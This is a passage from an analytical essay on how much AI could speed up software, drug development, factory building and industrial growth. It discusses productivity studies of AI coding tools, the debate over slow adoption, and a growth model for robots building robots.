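| | Write and test the code | Hours to months | Shorten it greatly and try many versions in parallel |
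| | Review and release | Hours to weeks | Shorten it, if people trust automated checks |
| | Win users | Months to years | Not much |
| New drug | Find a candidate and test it in cells and animals | 3 to 6 years | Skip weak candidates and test many others in parallel |
| | First trials in people, mainly for safety | Several months | Not much |
| | Trials of dose and effect | Several months to 2 years | Choose doses and patients better |
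| | Large comparative trials | 1 to 4 years | Use fewer patients, if the drug works well |
| | Regulator's review | 6 to 10 months in the US | Prepare the evidence faster |
| Factory | Find a site, get permits and connect power | Months to years | Prepare applications faster and apply at several sites |
| | Design the plant | Months | Shorten it greatly or reuse a design |
| | Construct it | 1 to 2 years | Schedule work better and build sections in parallel |
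| | Install machines and reach full output | 6 months to 2 years | Find faults faster |

Software development can speed up the most, because computers do most of the work and a failed test wastes little time or money. Drug development can speed up much less. Moderna settled the design of its COVID vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. Testing, manufacturing and review took up nearly all the time from then until US regulators authorised the vaccine in December.

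Better drugs would make trials smaller. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in survival, each group in a trial needs about

16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

patients, where *p* is the average survival rate of the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. If a drug raises one-year survival from 50% to 55%, each group needs about 1,600 patients. If it raises survival to 80%, about 40 are enough. This supports Amodei's point that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. But both trials have to follow their patients for a year, and a drug against ageing might need decades unless researchers find early signs that reliably predict its effect.

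Amodei guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of these discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA sequences behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see how to use them.

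These arguments are based on past successes, so they leave out the equally promising ideas on which brilliant people wasted years. When the same researchers make several discoveries, it may also be because an early success brought them money and a large laboratory. Amodei himself is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

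Others disagree with Amodei in both directions. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) predicts slower progress, on the grounds that institutions and laws get in the way more than he allows. In the comments on his essay on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that he had assumed too many physical limits. One argued that humanlike robots could run experiments at least ten times faster than people could. That is plausible where technicians cause the delay, but not where the delay is biological, as when researchers wait for a tumour to grow in a mouse.

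How long a factory takes to build depends heavily on what it makes and where it is. Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai car plant in January 2019 and delivered the first cars that December. TSMC announced its first Arizona chip factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Chip factories need far more exacting equipment, and Tesla had strong local government support and builders with a great deal of recent practice. The Shanghai plant shows that it is physically possible to build a large factory in about a year, but much of its speed came from cooperation and experience, which a better plan alone would not supply.

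### What happened when code became cheap

Software is also where AI has made cognitive work cheapest so far, so it is an early test. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and add to the main program. Staff had no spending limit on AI coding tools.

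Ten months later, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and removed company-wide trends using developers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, and He and colleagues regard their result as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

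Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on a smaller share of the changes. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but slower damage to the code might not show up for years.

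The company's bill for its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer. If AI added 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests, as the 1.46-fold estimate implies, each extra one cost about $60. Without AI, a developer who costs $15,000 a month and produces 21 pull requests costs about $700 per pull request. AI looks very profitable on these figures, provided the extra code is worth as much as the old code.

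Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards the customer. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted tools up to and including autonomous agents, the estimated increases were:

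- 17.3-fold in lines of code
- 2.8-fold in commits, the individual sets of changes that a developer saves
- 2.5-fold in pull requests
- 1.5-fold in the number of projects they worked on
- 1.3-fold in releases, the versions they published for others to use

The paper reports the 2.8-fold increase in commits as a 180% gain in coding activity. The much smaller gain in releases fits the weak-link argument. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At that elasticity, even unlimited AI output would raise the total by only 26% if the two start out equally important.

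Releases are an imperfect measure, since a team on a fixed schedule may put more into each version without publishing more often. Because developers were compared a year apart, other changes on GitHub could also be mistaken for effects of AI, although tests on non-AI tools gave some reassurance. But a similar pattern appeared outside GitHub. The number of new apps rose in most of the four online stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The stores also leave out software that firms build for their own use, where a gain would be harder to see.

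### Adoption, revenue and national productivity

Programmers have adopted AI very quickly. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, more than 70% of developers reported using it every day. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to over 30 million commits. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. This method measures use more reliably than a survey does, but it does not show whether the code earned any money.

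Revenue is a better measure of how much firms value AI. Patel argued in December 2025 that firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on models if they were as capable as people, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. He put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below that, which looks exaggerated. A wage bill of $20 trillion would be about 220 times the $90 billion a year that 01.me used for the industry, a difference of between two and three orders of magnitude. That gap is still very large, but revenue understates AI's value because competition pushes prices well below what the work is worth to the customer.

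National figures are harder still to interpret. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Workers' share of output fell to 53%, the lowest since records began in 1947. We would expect figures like these if AI were replacing some labour, but the faster growth began about three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't explain all of it.

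Estimates of productivity growth for single quarters also change a good deal after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, after cutting its first-quarter figure from 0.8% to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026). Its earlier revisions to hours worked had raised measured productivity growth for 2024 and 2025 without any change in output.

Even a large gain in one industry would be easy to miss in such data. Software is about 2% of US output. If the whole industry became 1.46 times as productive, as developers did at the company in He and colleagues' paper, national output would rise by less than 1%. The figures therefore rule out explosive growth today, but they can't show whether AI is having a modest effect or almost none.

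### Why firms adopt AI slowly

One explanation for the gap between what AI can do in tests and what it has done for the economy is that the main delays come after invention. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, and firms and workers then have to change how they operate. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners rearranged them around it, which took decades. Safety adds further delay where mistakes can kill. A widely used program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in a hospital study. On this view, better models would still spread only as fast as institutions could adopt them.

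Patel calls this kind of explanation "cope". He quotes a reply by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy immediately. An AI that could do whatever they do would find its place as quickly. Patel thinks it would be even easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a firm's messages and documents within minutes and acquire the skills the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring a stranger is also risky, but a firm that had one good instance could start another. Since firms hire people all the time but have hired so few AI workers, he concludes that the models still lack important abilities.

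The comparison with immigrants supports both sides. A programmer from abroad can often start work within weeks of arriving, but foreign doctors have usually had to repeat years of hospital training before they could practise in the United States, however skilled they were. Narayanan and Kapoor expect licensing to delay AI in the same way. An AI system also can't go to prison or lose a licence if it harms a patient, so a hospital might hesitate to use even a very capable one. And immigrants arrive gradually, while a developer might offer firms tens of millions of AI workers within a year. Firms would need time to find work for them all.

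The software company's experience also fits both explanations. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI and took around nine months to double. This looks like people and teams slowly learning to use a new tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the models also improved over the same months. The researchers tried to separate the two effects by looking for jumps in output after major model releases. They found an equally large jump after an invented release date in August 2025, so they could not distinguish the effect of better models from that of growing use. AI increased output by 44% in newer code but by only 12% in older code, where the gain was not statistically significant. Old code may require knowledge that current models can't pick up on the job, or the company's habits around it may have been hard to change.

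A trial could separate the explanations more clearly. For six months, firms would fill remote jobs that need no licence, such as bookkeeping, with either people or AI systems, chosen at random and given the same access to files and colleagues. If the AI systems started well but fell behind as the people learned the job, that would support Patel's explanation. If the AI systems did as well as the people throughout, and firms outside the trial still didn't use them, institutions would be the more likely cause. New firms offer a second test because they have no old routines to change. If institutions are the main obstacle, new firms should be able to use AI in place of most staff much sooner than established firms. If the models lack the ability, new firms will fail at this too.

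The result would matter for the route to takeoff through deployment. Adoption could surge once models learn like people if Patel is right, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even that advance would take a long time to spread through hospitals, banks and governments.

### Robots and the speed of industrial expansion

Patel thinks robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms. People need very little training to do useful work by remotely controlling existing robots, so the hardware is already good enough for many jobs. An AI that learned as quickly as a person would therefore solve much of robotics. Someone would still have to build the robots, and industry would expand fastest if robots could build more robots and the factories that make them.

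How fast it could double depends on how much a factory produces and how long a new one takes to build. Suppose factories produce new equipment worth *p* times their own cost each year, all of it goes into more factories, and each takes *τ* years to build. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *p* × e^(−*gτ*),

and industry doubles every 0.69/*g* years.

| Time to build a factory | Doubling time if *p* is 1 | Doubling time if *p* is 10 |
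|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 25 days |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 1 year | 15 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 8 months |

Making factories ten times as productive makes growth ten times as fast if new factories open without delay, but only about 2.6 times as fast if there is a two-year delay. The time an AI could save on permits and construction may therefore matter as much as what it does inside the factory. These figures ignore wear on the factories and the output that people consume, both of which would slow growth.

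Forethought's essay *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, and physical output might rise tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and with current physical technology the whole system could double about once a year. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves within days or weeks, as some living things do. The yearly doubling assumes that AI can do all cognitive work and robots can do the physical work without people. In the table, it corresponds to factories that each year produce equipment worth as much as they cost, and that take six months to build, which is faster than even Tesla managed in Shanghai.

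Converting existing factories is quicker than building new ones. The United States went from making about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 to about 48,000 in 1942, three doublings in two years, partly by converting car plants. Production reached 86,000 in 1943 but rose by only about 12% the next year. The world's car factories now make about 90 million vehicles a year. At 1.5 tonnes each, they weigh as much as 1.9 billion robots of 70 kilograms, which suggests that metal and factory space would not run out first. Robots also need precise gears, motors, batteries and chips, and car makers don't produce nearly enough of these for that many robots.

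After the conversion, the whole supply chain has to grow. If the number of robots doubles every year but the copper supply doubles every ten years, robot makers soon have to find a substitute or slow down. New mines often take more than a decade to go from discovery to production, partly because of geology and partly because of permits and local opposition. AI might shorten both kinds of delay, or find ways to use less of a scarce metal.

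Some forecasts assume industry gets past all these limits. A commenter on Amodei's essay expected that if AI beat the top human experts in 2027, energy production could grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if whoever was in control went as fast as possible. That requires 33 doublings in eight years, or about one every three months. In the table, growth can be this fast if factories produce ten times their own cost in equipment each year and take six months to build. But the sunlight reaching Earth carries less than 10,000 times the power people now use, so nearly all the growth would have to happen in space.
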